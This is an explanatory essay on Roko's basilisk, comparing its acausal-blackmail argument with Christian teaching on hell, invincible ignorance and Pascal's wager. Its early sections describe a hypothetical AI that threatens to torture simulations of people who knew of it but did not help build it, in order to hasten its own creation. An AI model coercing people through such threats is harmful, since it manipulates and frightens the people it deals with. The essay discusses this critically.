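# Roko's basilisk, Christian hell and the missionary's "Then why did you tell me?" joke

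## Roko's argument and the critics who compared it to hell

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that is good to nearly everyone but punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. It is named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because in most versions merely learning of the argument puts a person in danger.

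Many readers have compared this to the Christian hell, because in both an enormously powerful being, supposedly on humanity's side, torments people after their deaths for having failed it. People who never heard of the AI are safe from it, much as many Christians hold that God does not blame those who never heard the Christian message. Telling people about the AI therefore seems to endanger them. In an anecdote of Annie Dillard's, an Inuit hunter makes the same complaint about Christianity when he asks a priest why the priest told him about God and sin. How well the comparison fits depends on what Roko wrote, which differs from what most people have heard.

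### What Roko wrote

Roko's post of 23 July 2010 was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Some LessWrong members thought that saving the world from a badly designed AI mattered more than anything else. The burden was that they felt they should give all they could to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), and felt guilty about what this did to the people close to them.

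Roko's argument starts from a benevolent AI like the one Yudkowsky had proposed, a superintelligence that pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would prevent deaths, and more than 150,000 people die each day, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on a wiki critical of LessWrong. Because each day of delay means more deaths, the AI has a reason to prefer that people had built it sooner.

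The AI cannot send a message into the past, so Roko turned to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Suppose two players must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the standard theory, causal decision theory, recommends it. But if the players are exact copies of each other, they will choose alike, and the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating then looks better, even though neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky had devised "timeless decision theory" to get this result. An agent that follows it considers such correlations as well as causes.

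Roko noticed that a blackmailer could use the same correlation. LessWrong's wiki article illustrates this with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will run later. Bob does things Alice likes if she left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that Bob will exist, so she seems forced to pay before it does. LessWrong members call such a deal "acausal" because nothing passes between the parties. The AI in Roko's post "may have precommitted", or bound itself to punish people even when punishment can no longer change what anyone did. The most common objection to the argument is that the AI would have no reason to follow through.

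If the people concerned had died long before, the AI would simulate them to predict what they would do and then to punish them for it. Many on LessWrong believed that a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person, so they thought they themselves would be the ones punished.

The punishment would fall on a small group. Roko wrote that the AI might punish "all potential donors who knew about existential risks", dangers that could destroy humanity or its future, if they gave less than all their disposable income to the cause. Knowing beforehand was thus a condition of punishment, and without that condition nobody would have thought of comparing the victims with people who never heard the gospel. But Roko drew the line loosely. He wrote that people "currently ignoring the problem" could look forward to a world of "fun and plenty", and that phrase covers people who had heard of the danger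 and did nothing as well as people who had never heard of it. The victims were people already trying to help. He guessed that the AI would punish "the least generous half" of them, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for all their disposable income. Roko himself called their future "a living hell", if only as an everyday figure of speech.

He also offered an escape, the trick named in the post's title. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe. A donor who buys a lottery ticket and firmly resolves to give away the winnings will therefore win in some branch and satisfy the AI. Roko's larger conclusion was that nobody should build this kind of AI. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates, and Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks".

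### How the threat came to cover everyone who hears of it

In the popular version, the AI threatens everyone who has heard of the basilisk and fails to help, not only donors. Most of this difference comes from one remark in the post. Roko suggested that a frightened donor might give more, then added that for anyone "thinking like that" the AI would be "even more likely to want to punish you". This follows from the case of Alice and Bob. The threat can only influence someone who has a good model of the AI, and a person who has worked through the argument has a better one. Commenters under the post complained that reading it had made them more likely targets.

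That version led easily to one in which hearing about the AI is enough to put a person at risk. RationalWiki's editors warn that reading their article exposes the reader to the hypothetical punishment, though they add that "technically" the threat covers only people who knew how important the task was and did too little. Albert Burneko's Defector column *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) describes an AI that punishes everyone who anticipated it and either worked against it or refused to take part. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* expects the machines to punish anyone who did not help them, and does not make knowledge a condition. Ignorance therefore protects nobody in the sitcom's version, which makes it unlike any doctrine that excuses the ignorant.

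Yudkowsky's reaction did much to spread the story. He called Roko an idiot and wrote, in capitals, that only thinking about such blackmailers in detail could give them a motive. Within four hours he had deleted the post and the discussion under it, and he banned the topic until October 2015. Outsiders concluded that he believed the argument. He later explained that he thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong but feared that some variant might work, and that he was treating it as a possible information hazard, meaning information that can cause harm by being known or spread. In December 2010, a few months after the deletion, Roko made a complaint similar to the hunter's, writing, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

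### Critics who saw a religion

With discussion banned on LessWrong, RationalWiki was for several years the main public source on the affair, and its editors gave religion a prominent place in their account. They suggest replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer", and write that donors who give too little may be "condemning themselves to Hell". In a footnote on the knowledge condition, they add that many theologians, particularly Christian and Islamic ones, have held that people who die without hearing of the true religion will be saved or will get a chance to accept it, while those who heard and rejected it go to hell.

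The footnote calls this an "amusing parallel" and names no theologian. The parallel fits the popular version of the basilisk better than Roko's post, because the damned in the footnote heard the message and rejected it, whereas Roko's victims heard it, agreed with it and gave money, but not enough. They most resemble lukewarm believers. RationalWiki's editors concede one difference, which is that the choice is not quite between serving the AI and going to hell, since the AI might punish a simulation of someone who died centuries earlier and never had any dealings with it.

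David Auerbach brought the story to a wide readership in July 2014 with an article in *Slate*, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He wrote that Yudkowsky and many LessWrong members believe the singularity (the point at which AI improves itself beyond human reach) will bring about something like a machine God, and that the basilisk is "forbidden knowledge" for those who accept the premises. He worried less about the basilisk than about people who think they have "transcended conventional morality", a worry that does not depend on the basilisk's resemblance to religion.

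Sally Adee made the comparison more bluntly in *Redux*, on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, calling the basilisk "basically the deal offered by most religions." In her description of the deal, an omnipotent and benevolent superintelligence will torture you forever if you do not believe in it and support its agenda. "Most religions" is too strong, since plenty of them have no eternal hell, but the description fits one kind of Christian preaching. Adee also saw in the basilisk a mixture of religion and utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and she suspected that new religions built around AI would combine the same two things.

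Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, described the religious side of the basilisk as "implicit religion", a term scholars use for commitments that take a religious form among people who do not regard them as religious. Her paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) appeared in the journal *Implicit Religion*. The title alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to live as a believer because the possible gain is infinite and the loss finite. Singler finds the implicit religion in the expectation of a coming superintelligence with purposes of its own. She is interested in the fact that this expectation flourished in a community that aimed to perfect human reason and held religion in contempt.

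Singler claimed less than some who cite her. In *Don't Read This Post* (2016), which contains the abstract of an earlier conference version, she said outright that she would not debate whether the thought experiment was valid. Her subject was how forums such as LessWrong police the line between the religious and the secular. A sceptic might reply that "implicit religion" is broad enough to include a revolutionary party or a devoted football crowd. Even if the category fits LessWrong perfectly, her finding is about a community and doesn't show whether any of Roko's premises is false.

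Later writers have mostly been less careful. World of Weird Things' *why peter thiel embraced roko's basilisk* (2025) calls the idea the Pascal's wager of people who await the singularity, and offers it, as a guess, to explain the investor Peter Thiel's talk of doomsday. A blogger writing in July 2026, in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), saw a vengeful God casting people into hell, "nothing more, nothing less", and inferred that anyone the story frightens is not reasoning scientifically. The first part leaves out Roko's main idea. The God in that description punishes because he is angry, and Roko's AI would punish in order to have given people a reason to act, without any anger at all. (The essayist Ed Simon and the novelist Charles Stross made a narrower comparison, with Calvinism.)

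The narrator of Ben Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (Sci Phi Journal, 2022) points out a difference that the critics had overlooked. Certain Christians must make sure everyone hears their news, the narrator observes, while believers in the basilisk had to keep theirs to themselves, "a kind of reverse-evangelism".

### How many people believed it

Much of this criticism assumes that a group of people believed the argument, which LessWrong's members have long disputed. The fullest reply is Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Bensinger wrote that other users promptly rejected the argument and that Roko had meant it as a reason not to build the AI. He added that nobody who accused people of using it to solicit donations had ever cited a case. He blamed the confusion partly on the ban, which had kept members from explaining themselves, and partly on the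 temptation to round off strange ideas "to the nearest religious trope".

He was right about Roko's purpose, as the remark about pitchforks shows. The evidence about belief is a little less clear. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares, and distressed readers wrote to RationalWiki's editors asking for help. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, said it was foolish not to take the idea seriously.

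The best numbers come from a reader survey in the spring of 2016, which drew 3,083 respondents according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016). In the figures that RationalWiki reprints, 142 people (8.8%) said they had at some point felt some sort of anxiety about the basilisk, another 189 (11.8%) said they had but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said they had not. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the percentages can't be generalized to all LessWrong readers, and anyone the idea had driven away, as it did Roko, was less likely to take part.

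In the same survey, only 75 people (5.1%) called Roko's argument correct without qualification, but another 339 (23.1%) called it correct and thought its conclusions failed to apply for some other reason. So although few respondents thought they were in danger, 28.2% thought the argument was correct. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 804 people reported at least a few seconds, far more than had reported any anxiety, and 711 of those 804 said an hour or less. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to MIRI. This doesn't show that anyone used the argument to raise money, because people who take AI risk seriously are more likely both to worry about a basilisk and to donate.

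### Whether the likeness is an objection

Even if the critics are right that the basilisk is a modern version of hell, it is not obvious that this should trouble anyone who finds the argument convincing. The comparison works as a refutation only for people who already think the doctrine of hell is false, and even they need a reason why the basilisk must be false if hell is. A Christian could accept the resemblance and think no worse of Roko's reasoning.

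The comparison can still be useful, because an objection to one argument may carry over to another with the same structure. Roko himself said in 2020 that his proposal falls to the same reply as Pascal's wager. The likeness may also explain why the story grips people. Someone who grew up with hellfire sermons, or merely in a culture full of them, is already familiar with the idea of a judge who knows everything and punishes after death. That is a reason to distrust the fear the basilisk produces, but it doesn't affect whether the decision theory is sound.

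The moral objection to hell, that such punishment would be monstrous, does little to refute Roko's argument, because Roko had already agreed with it. He wrote, "Of course this would be unjust", and wanted a different design for the AI for that reason. A person who finds hell unjust can doubt that God would allow it, or refuse to worship a God who does, but cannot prevent such a God from existing. Roko, however, was writing to people who hoped to build the AI and could decide not to.

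## The missionary joke and Christian teaching on those who never heard

Annie Dillard tells the joke in *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974), her book about watching nature beside a creek in Virginia. An Inuit hunter asks the local missionary priest whether he would go to hell if he did not know about God and sin. The priest says no. "Then why," asks the hunter, "did you tell me?"

Dillard wrote "Eskimo", the usual English word in 1974, which many Inuit now reject. The word also covers the Yupik peoples of Alaska and Siberia, so calling the hunter Inuit is partly a guess.

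### Where the joke comes from

Dillard introduces the story by saying that she read it somewhere and "can't find where". The quotation site Quotewise has both her full wording and a shorter version, set out as a dialogue, that omits this remark. People who see only the short version naturally assume that Dillard made up the exchange. Friendly Letter's *Annie Dillard's Birthday* (2026), a blogger's tribute, includes the exchange in a list of her sayings without naming the book. The short version also omits that the hunter asks his question "earnestly", which suggests that he wants an answer and isn't trying to trick the priest.

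Her source is unknown. Dillard says in *Books by Annie Dillard*, a page on her website, that she wrote *Pilgrim* from journals "full of facts", and she retells several other stories about Arctic peoples in the book. She may have found this one in an explorer's or missionary's memoir. It could equally be an old joke already told about some other mission.

Dillard tells the story near the end of a chapter called "Spring", to make a point about knowledge more than about hell. She has been describing the animals she sees in pond water under a microscope. She doesn't much enjoy looking at them and does it as a moral exercise, because they are real and she can't pretend otherwise. After the hunter's question she turns to her own case. It would be fine if she had never known about the rotifers and plankton, but she has seen them and must now take them into account. Then she quotes Einstein on keeping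 a "holy curiosity" and takes the microscope down from its shelf. For Dillard, knowing something creates an obligation, and she responds by going to look for more. When people apply the joke to the basilisk, they usually draw the opposite moral, that somebody should have kept quiet.

It is also unknown who first applied the joke to the basilisk. In June 2014, users of the community weblog MetaFilter discussed the basilisk at length in *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), and two of them had the same thought without mentioning the joke. One, treepour, a former Christian fundamentalist who reported a panic attack on reading the opening post, described the basilisk as a hell without theology that threatens only people who hear "the gospel truth". The other, kewb, likened it to the Catholic distinction between invincible and vincible ignorance, which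 is the doctrine behind the priest's answer in the joke.

### The ignorance that excuses

The priest is presumably Catholic, though Anglican priests also worked as missionaries in the Arctic. In Catholic moral theology, ignorance is invincible if a person could not have overcome it, and vincible if they could have done so with reasonable effort. Only invincible ignorance excuses a person completely, because people are to blame only for what they in some way choose.

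Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic teaching, gives the example in his *Summa Theologiae* of an archer who takes proper care but kills a passer-by he did not know was on the road. The archer did not will the death, so it is not his sin. An archer who never bothered to look would be at fault, because he chose to be careless. Aquinas adds that people sin through ignorance only when they fail to learn what they have a duty to know, which does not include geometry.

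Aquinas describes a man who wants to stay ignorant so that he will have an excuse for sinning, or so that nothing will hold him back from it. Theologians call this affected ignorance, and they think it makes the sin worse. So a hunter who guessed what the priest was going to say and ran away to avoid hearing it would not be excused.

kewb's comparison fails at this point because running away from the basilisk would work. Roko's AI spares the ignorant because a threat can't influence them, whether or not they are to blame for not knowing. Someone who suspects that a dangerous argument exists and refuses to read it can't be influenced by the threat any more than someone in a remote village who has never heard of it. When Yudkowsky told LessWrong's members not to think about such blackmailers in detail, he was recommending something close to affected ignorance, and on the argument's own terms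 it was good advice. It came too late for those who had already thought the argument through. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, some of them tried to work out how to erase the evidence of their own lives so that the AI could not reconstruct them, but nobody could hope to hide from the Christian God that way.

The joke also assumes that the hunter loses his excuse once the priest has spoken. Francisco de Vitoria, a Spanish Dominican, rejected this assumption in *De Indis*, his 1539 lectures on the Spanish conquests in the Americas. He argued that the peoples there did not sin by declining to believe in Christianity when they first heard it announced. A bare announcement gave them no good reason to believe, he thought, and accepting one on a matter as serious as salvation would be rash. They would have a duty to believe if Christians offered them persuasive arguments and backed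 these up by living decently. Vitoria doubted that this had happened, since he had heard of many crimes and no miracles. On his view, the hunter may be no worse off after one conversation, and a persuasive and kindly priest would put him at more risk than a bad one.

Al-Ghazali, a Persian theologian who died in 1111, made a similar distinction for Islam in *Faysal al-Tafriqa*, a treatise on who counts as an unbeliever. In Qur'an 17:15, God says that he punishes nobody until he has sent a messenger. Al-Ghazali excused people who had never heard Muhammad's name, but not those who lived near Muslims, knew about the Prophet's character and miracles, and rejected him anyway. He also excused a group in between, who had heard since childhood that a liar called Muhammad had pretended to be a prophet, because this slander gave them no reason to look into the matter.

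The popular version of the basilisk, which endangers anyone who has merely heard of it, is much harsher than the teaching of Vitoria or al-Ghazali. Roko's own reasoning is closer to theirs, since his threat works best on people who understand the AI well. But the two theologians asked whether a person had been given good reason to believe, while in Roko's argument it matters only whether the threat could change what the person did.

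### What the priest's answer leaves out

The priest's "no" is correct about one sin, unbelief. Aquinas held that people who have heard nothing about the faith do not sin by lacking it. He cited John 15:22, where Jesus says of those who rejected him that they would have no sin if he had not come and spoken to them. Aquinas followed Augustine in taking this to refer only to the sin of not believing in Christ, though the verse alone would support the hunter's complaint. If people who never heard go to hell, he said, it is for their other sins, which cannot be forgiven without faith.

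The other sins matter because, on the Catholic view, the hunter already knew about them. Paul writes in Romans that gentiles without scripture still have a law written on their hearts. Under paragraph 1860 of the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992), nobody counts as ignorant of the basic principles of morality. A hunter who murdered a rival could not plead that no priest had warned him, but he might have an excuse if he broke a less obvious rule in good faith. Under paragraph 1793, a person who does wrong through invincible ignorance is not guilty, but the act is still an evil, and the Church should try to correct the mistake. This already gives the priest a modest reason to speak, since an innocent mistake can still hurt somebody.

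The Jesuit missionary Francis Xavier faced nearly the same question in Japan. In a letter of January 1552, he reported that people there had asked him why God had left their country without the gospel for so long. He replied that they had always had God's law, since even a man who grew up alone on a mountain would know that killing and stealing were wrong. His converts also asked whether prayer could free their dead parents and children from hell. He told them it could not, and wrote that they wept. Xavier would probably have answered yes to the hunter's question, whereas the joke depends on the missionary answering no.

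In Catholic teaching, ignorance does not save even someone with no serious sin to answer for, because salvation is a gift that people need God's help to receive. In his *Disputed Questions on Truth*, Aquinas considers a person who grows up in a forest among wild animals. If salvation requires belief in particular doctrines, such a person seems to be lost through no fault of his own. Aquinas answers that if he followed his natural reason in seeking good and avoiding evil, God would certainly either reveal to him inwardly what he had to believe or send him a preacher, as he sent Peter to the Roman centurion Cornelius. On this account, one answer to the hunter's question in the joke is that he may have been doing his best, and the priest may be the help that God sent.

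Pius IX was more willing to say that people could reach heaven without hearing a preacher. In *Quanto conficiamur moerore*, an 1863 letter to the Italian bishops, he first condemned Catholics who thought that people could gain eternal life while living apart from the true faith. He then said that people in invincible ignorance can attain it through God's light and grace if they keep the natural law, are ready to obey God and live honestly. He added that God lets nobody suffer eternal punishment without deliberate sin. Ignorance therefore removes the charge of unbelief, but salvation still depends on how the person lives and on what God does. In an 1854 address, Pius had also said that nobody could mark the limits of such ignorance, given how much peoples, countries and minds differ, so the priest in the joke could not promise the hunter that he would escape hell.

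The Second Vatican Council took the same position in 1964, in section 16 of *Lumen Gentium*, its document on the Church. *Lumen Gentium* says that people who do not know the gospel through no fault of their own can attain salvation if they sincerely seek God and, with the help of grace, try to do his will as their conscience shows it to them. Catholics often quote that sentence. The section later says that people have often let the devil deceive them and exchanged God's truth for a lie, and that others live and die without God, exposed to despair. The bishops gave this as a reason to support missions. The American theologian Ralph Martin wrote *Will Many Be Saved?* (2012) largely to complain that Catholics had forgotten this part. He has a point about the text, since the bishops said that such people *can* be saved but did not estimate how many are.

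Paragraphs 846 to 848 of the *Catechism* bring these teachings together. People who know that God founded the Catholic Church as necessary, and who refuse to enter it or stay in it, cannot be saved. This does not apply to those who are ignorant of Christ and the Church through no fault of their own, though the Church still has a duty to preach to them. The condition in paragraph 846 looks much like the basilisk's, because it too applies only to people who know. But someone who has merely heard that Catholics consider their Church necessary, and who sincerely thinks they are mistaken, does not obviously know that it is necessary.

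### What a missionary could reply

The hunter is right that knowledge increases what God will hold him to, and a missionary should probably begin by conceding this. In Luke 12, Jesus tells a parable about two servants who fail to do what their master wants. The one who knew his master's wishes gets a severe beating. The one who did not know is still beaten, but lightly, so ignorance reduces his punishment without removing it. *Lumen Gentium* likewise warns in section 14 that Catholics who fail to live up to the grace they have received will face a stricter judgment.

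The missionary can then say that the message brings help as well as liability. The Church holds that the hunter had sins on his conscience before the priest arrived, and now he can have baptism, confession and the other sacraments. Pius XII wrote in *Mystici Corporis* (1943) that people outside the Church may be related to it by an unconscious desire, but lack many of its helps and cannot be sure of their salvation. Christians also regard knowing God as a good in itself and as most of what heaven consists of, and the hunter can begin to know him in this life.

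Learning about the basilisk brings no comparable benefit. People are in no danger from it until they learn of it, and all they gain by learning is a chance to avoid punishment by helping to create it.

This reply works better the less likely the hunter was to be saved without the priest. If hardly anyone meets Pius IX's conditions without the sacraments, the priest has helped him greatly, but if nearly everyone does, the priest has helped him only a little and given him a new way to fail. The hunter's question is therefore harder for a missionary who thinks most unevangelised people are saved than for one who thinks few are.

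The priest could also say that he was obeying Jesus, who told his disciples to preach the gospel to every creature. In 1975, the year after Dillard's book came out, Pope Paul VI addressed a version of the hunter's question in *Evangelii Nuntiandi*, his letter on preaching the gospel. Some Catholics were asking why anyone should preach if an upright heart was enough for salvation. Paul VI granted that God can save people whom no preacher reaches, but asked whether Christians could themselves be saved if they failed to preach out of negligence, fear or shame. This answer to the hunter is candid but slightly chilling, because it means that the priest spoke partly for his own sake. It also leaves open whether the hunter is better off. To settle that, a Christian has to add that God would not command something that harms the people it is meant to serve.

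Believers in the basilisk would seem to have similar orders. Several commenters on MetaFilter pointed out that an AI that wanted to be built sooner would want as many people as possible to hear the threat, so spreading it would be the best way to please the AI. A missionary need not choose between obeying God and protecting the listener, since he believes God wants the listener's good. Nobody could assume that about an AI that was threatening the listener with torture.

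### Turning the joke into an argument against its premise

Some Protestants accept the hunter's reasoning and use it to argue that the priest was wrong. They are exclusivists, who think nobody is saved without explicit faith in Christ, although many make exceptions, such as for infants. David Platt, a Baptist pastor, makes the argument in *Radical* (2010), a popular book urging American Christians to take missions more seriously. If people went to heaven because they had never heard of Jesus, telling them about him could only reduce their chances, since some would reject him and be lost. The kindest thing a Christian could do would be to stay at home. But Jesus commanded his followers to tell everyone, and he would not have commanded them to do harm, so Platt concludes that ignorance does not save people.

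Platt's argument is fairly good against the view that *everyone* who never hears is saved. It gives much less support to exclusivism, which holds that *nobody* who never hears is saved, apart from the exceptions. Pius IX and the bishops at the Council held that some of the unevangelised may reach heaven, under conditions that many may not meet. If they are right, preaching could save people who would otherwise have been lost, so Platt's argument does not count against their view. The argument also depends on judging harm only by who reaches heaven, which leaves out the other goods that a missionary thinks he brings.

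Many exclusivists believe that children who die in infancy go to heaven, which creates another problem for Platt's argument. By his reasoning, growing up harms a child, who loses a guaranteed place in heaven and might go to hell. Exclusivists do not conclude that dead infants are lost. They say that God has reasons for wanting people to grow up and choose. But someone who thinks that ignorance saves can give the same explanation for why God wants people to hear the gospel. An exclusivist who wants to keep both the exception for infants and Platt's argument needs to explain why losing a guarantee of heaven is acceptable when a child grows up but absurd when someone hears the gospel.

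One can also defend missions without settling who is saved in this life. Latter-day Saints teach that the dead can hear the gospel and accept it, in which case ignorance only postpones the choice and nobody gains by it. The evangelical philosopher William Lane Craig suggested in a 1989 article that God may have arranged history so that those who never hear the gospel and are lost would not have accepted it anyway. Nobody would then go to hell merely for lack of a missionary, though it is hard to see what evidence anyone could have for such an arrangement.

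Finally, Platt's argument assumes that the command to preach is good, which the hunter has no reason to accept. He can use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion: punishing people for not knowing would be unjust, so the ignorant are safe and the priest should have left him alone. An exclusivist can answer his question directly by saying that he would have gone to hell if nobody had told him. The hunter would presumably then ask whether his father, who died before the priest came, is in hell.

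## Pascal's wager and whether telling someone harms them

Whether the priest harmed the hunter by speaking depends partly on how likely the hunter would have been to reach heaven if the priest had said nothing. Pascal's wager, the argument critics most often compare to the basilisk, is a way to weigh such chances, though it needs some changes first.

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, left the argument in unfinished notes. He thought reason cannot settle whether God exists, but everyone has to live either as a believer or not, so people should compare what each choice might bring them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the best-known version as a table, in which f1, f2 and f3 stand for any finite amounts of good or bad.

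| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Live as a believer | ∞ | f1 |
| Do not | f2 | f3 |

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the chance that God exists and f1, f2 and f3 are finite values, believing is worth ∞ × p + f1 × (1 − p), which is infinite as long as p is above zero. Not believing is worth f2 × p + f3 × (1 − p), which is finite. Even a tiny chance that God exists therefore outweighs every earthly pleasure, and only someone who puts that chance at zero can ignore the argument.

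The infinite value in the table is the reward of heaven. Philosophers disagree about whether Pascal thought hell infinitely bad, but the argument would still work if unbelievers suffered only a mild disappointment. The basilisk argument relies almost entirely on threat. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* notes that Roko's post offered no reward except escaping punishment, and that the punishment, though enormous, doesn't seem to be infinite. Pascal also assured his readers that believing would make them happier and better people in this life, whereas Roko's donors would lose all their spare money.

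Since the punishment is finite, its probability matters. The next table uses invented numbers. The chance that the AI comes to exist and punishes people is 0.001, the punishment does a person 10,000 units of harm, and helping the AI does them 5.

| | The AI exists and punishes | It does not | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aware and not helping | −10,000 | 0 | −10 |
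| Aware and helping | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Someone who has heard of the AI does better to help, because 5 is less than 10. But the unaware person never does worse than either of the others, and sometimes does much better. This holds for any numbers, as long as helping requires some sacrifice and the punishment hurts. Decision theorists say that one option "superdominates" another if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best, and it is strictly better in at least one case. In the basilisk's table, ignorance superdominates both other options. Pascal's notes begin with an argument that believing superdominates not believing.

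Nobody can choose ignorance after reading the table. That choice belongs to whoever is thinking of telling them.

Pascal's table has no row for people who have never heard of God. He insisted that his readers could not decline to bet, because they were already living either as if God exists or as if he doesn't, and the same is true of people who have never heard his argument. One could add such a row, but theologians disagree about what to write in it.

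The tables also differ in whether a person's choice can affect the probability of each column. The calculation assumes that it can't. That is a safe assumption for God, who does not come into existence because people believe in him, but helping the AI is supposed to make it more likely to exist. Sally Adee warned her readers on The Last Word on Nothing that she had raised the chance of the AI existing by telling them about it. If she is right, anyone who spreads the story also increases the danger to everybody who already knows it.

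The table also omits the choice Roko favoured, which was to make sure nobody built such an AI. For this reason, Rob Bensinger objected in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* to calling the argument a version of Pascal's wager.

### Rival gods and rival AIs

The best-known objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". The philosopher J. L. Mackie added that salvation might be found only among the Anabaptists, the Mormons or the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to produce more candidates by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. The narrator of Ben Roth's story in Sci Phi Journal prefers a God who exists much as Christians think but is testing people's intelligence and damns those who believed without enough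 evidence.

Defenders of the wager usually answer that some of these gods are more likely than others. George Schlesinger proposed choosing the most probable bet when several have infinite expected value. James Franklin pointed out that Pascal was writing for worldly Parisians of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replied that these Parisians knew about Jews, Muslims and several kinds of Protestant. According to the philosophy article *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, some people are blameless or even praiseworthy for considering only one religion, so there could also be a Jewish Pascal and a Muslim Pascal. This may excuse a person for making the bet, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to make the same one.

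Ordinary infinity works poorly for comparing gods, because a one-in-ten chance of ∞ is worth exactly as much as a certainty of it. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) instead use John Conway's surreal numbers, in which an infinite quantity ω is larger than half of ω. They imagine a woman who takes three gods seriously. Zeus gives his followers ω and everyone else −ω. Athena gives everyone ω. Apollo gives atheists ω and everyone else −ω. If the woman gives Zeus a probability of 0.5 and Apollo 0.1, she should follow Zeus. If she gives Zeus 0.1 and Apollo 0.2, she should be an atheist. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager doesn't remove the need to weigh the evidence, since the best bet depends on how likely each god is. In this example, the choice between Zeus and atheism depends only on which of Zeus and Apollo is more likely, because Athena treats everyone alike, as does a universe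 with no gods.

The basilisk argument's equivalent of Apollo is an AI that punishes the people who helped to create it. RationalWiki suggests AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its tortured existence. It reports that Yudkowsky said in the original discussion that an opposing AI was as reasonable to postulate as Roko's. It also cites a 2020 tweet in which Roko accepted this objection.

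With finite stakes, a rival AI that punishes helpers equally harshly can make helping pointless even if it is less likely than Roko's AI. On the invented numbers above, refusing has an expected loss of 10. Helping has an expected loss of 5, plus 10,000 times the chance of the rival. The two are equal when that chance is 0.0005, which is half the chance of Roko's AI.

But the rival may not be even half as likely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one* objected that nobody will pick an AI at random from all possible minds, so the argument has to be about the AIs people are likely to build. This is a good reply, because an AI that wants to exist sooner has some reason to threaten people who don't help build it, and it is harder to see why one would torture its own supporters. *Roko’s basilisk may work on humans*, a dissenting forum post, adds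 that AIs able to threaten people across time should also be able to cooperate with one another instead of competing.

In an angry comment under Roko's post, reproduced in LessWrong's wiki article, Yudkowsky had suggested a gentler rival AI. This friendly AI could undo the effects of whatever people had done because of real blackmail, so blackmailers would gain nothing. It would not need to torture anyone, and its builders would have an obvious reason to want it. Still, the many-gods objection works much better against someone who thinks all imaginable AIs are equally likely than against someone with a definite theory of which AI is coming.

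### When telling someone helps

Suppose a person who never hears the gospel has a chance s0 of going to heaven, and a person who hears it accepts it with probability a. Suppose also that everyone who accepts it goes to heaven and everyone who refuses it goes to hell. Hearing the gospel then changes a person's chance of heaven from s0 to a, so telling them helps only if a is greater than s0. The figures below are invented and use a = 0.3.

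| Chance of heaven if untold (s0) | Chance if told (a) | Effect of telling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the joke's assumption) | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0 (strict exclusivism) | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The priest tells the hunter that ignorance would have kept him out of hell, which is the case in the top row. There, even the most persuasive preacher could at best leave the hunter no worse off. In the other rows, the priest does good by telling him, and does more good if he preaches well.

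Pascal's arithmetic could not produce these results, because if heaven is worth ∞, a hunter with any chance of reaching it already has an infinite expected value, and improving his chance adds nothing. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek used the same problem to argue against the wager. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expectation as a believer. So does someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance of ending up a believer. Chen and Rubio's numbers avoid this problem, because raising the hunter's chance from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.1ω, which is worth more than any earthly good.

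The assumption that everyone who refuses is lost is harsher than much Christian teaching. Vitoria, for instance, thought that people could reject a bare announcement of Christianity without sin. Let r be the chance that someone who refuses still goes to heaven. A person who has been told then has a chance of a + (1 − a) × r. If refusing leaves people's chances unchanged, r equals s0, and telling them improves their chances by a × (1 − s0), which is never negative. With a = 0.3 and s0 = 0.2, the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.24. Telling people would then do no harm even if the ignorant were certain of heaven, as the joke assumes. The hunter's complaint therefore requires both that ignorance protects people and that hearing and refusing is worse than never having heard.

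For the basilisk the answer is the same whatever the numbers. In the table above, a person who has been told loses 5 by helping or an expected 10 by refusing, and the untold person loses nothing. A smaller probability or a milder punishment reduces the damage but cannot turn it into a benefit. (Roko himself thought the danger greater than the table does. In December 2010 he put the probability of harm at something like 1 in 500, which would double the expected cost of refusing to 20.)

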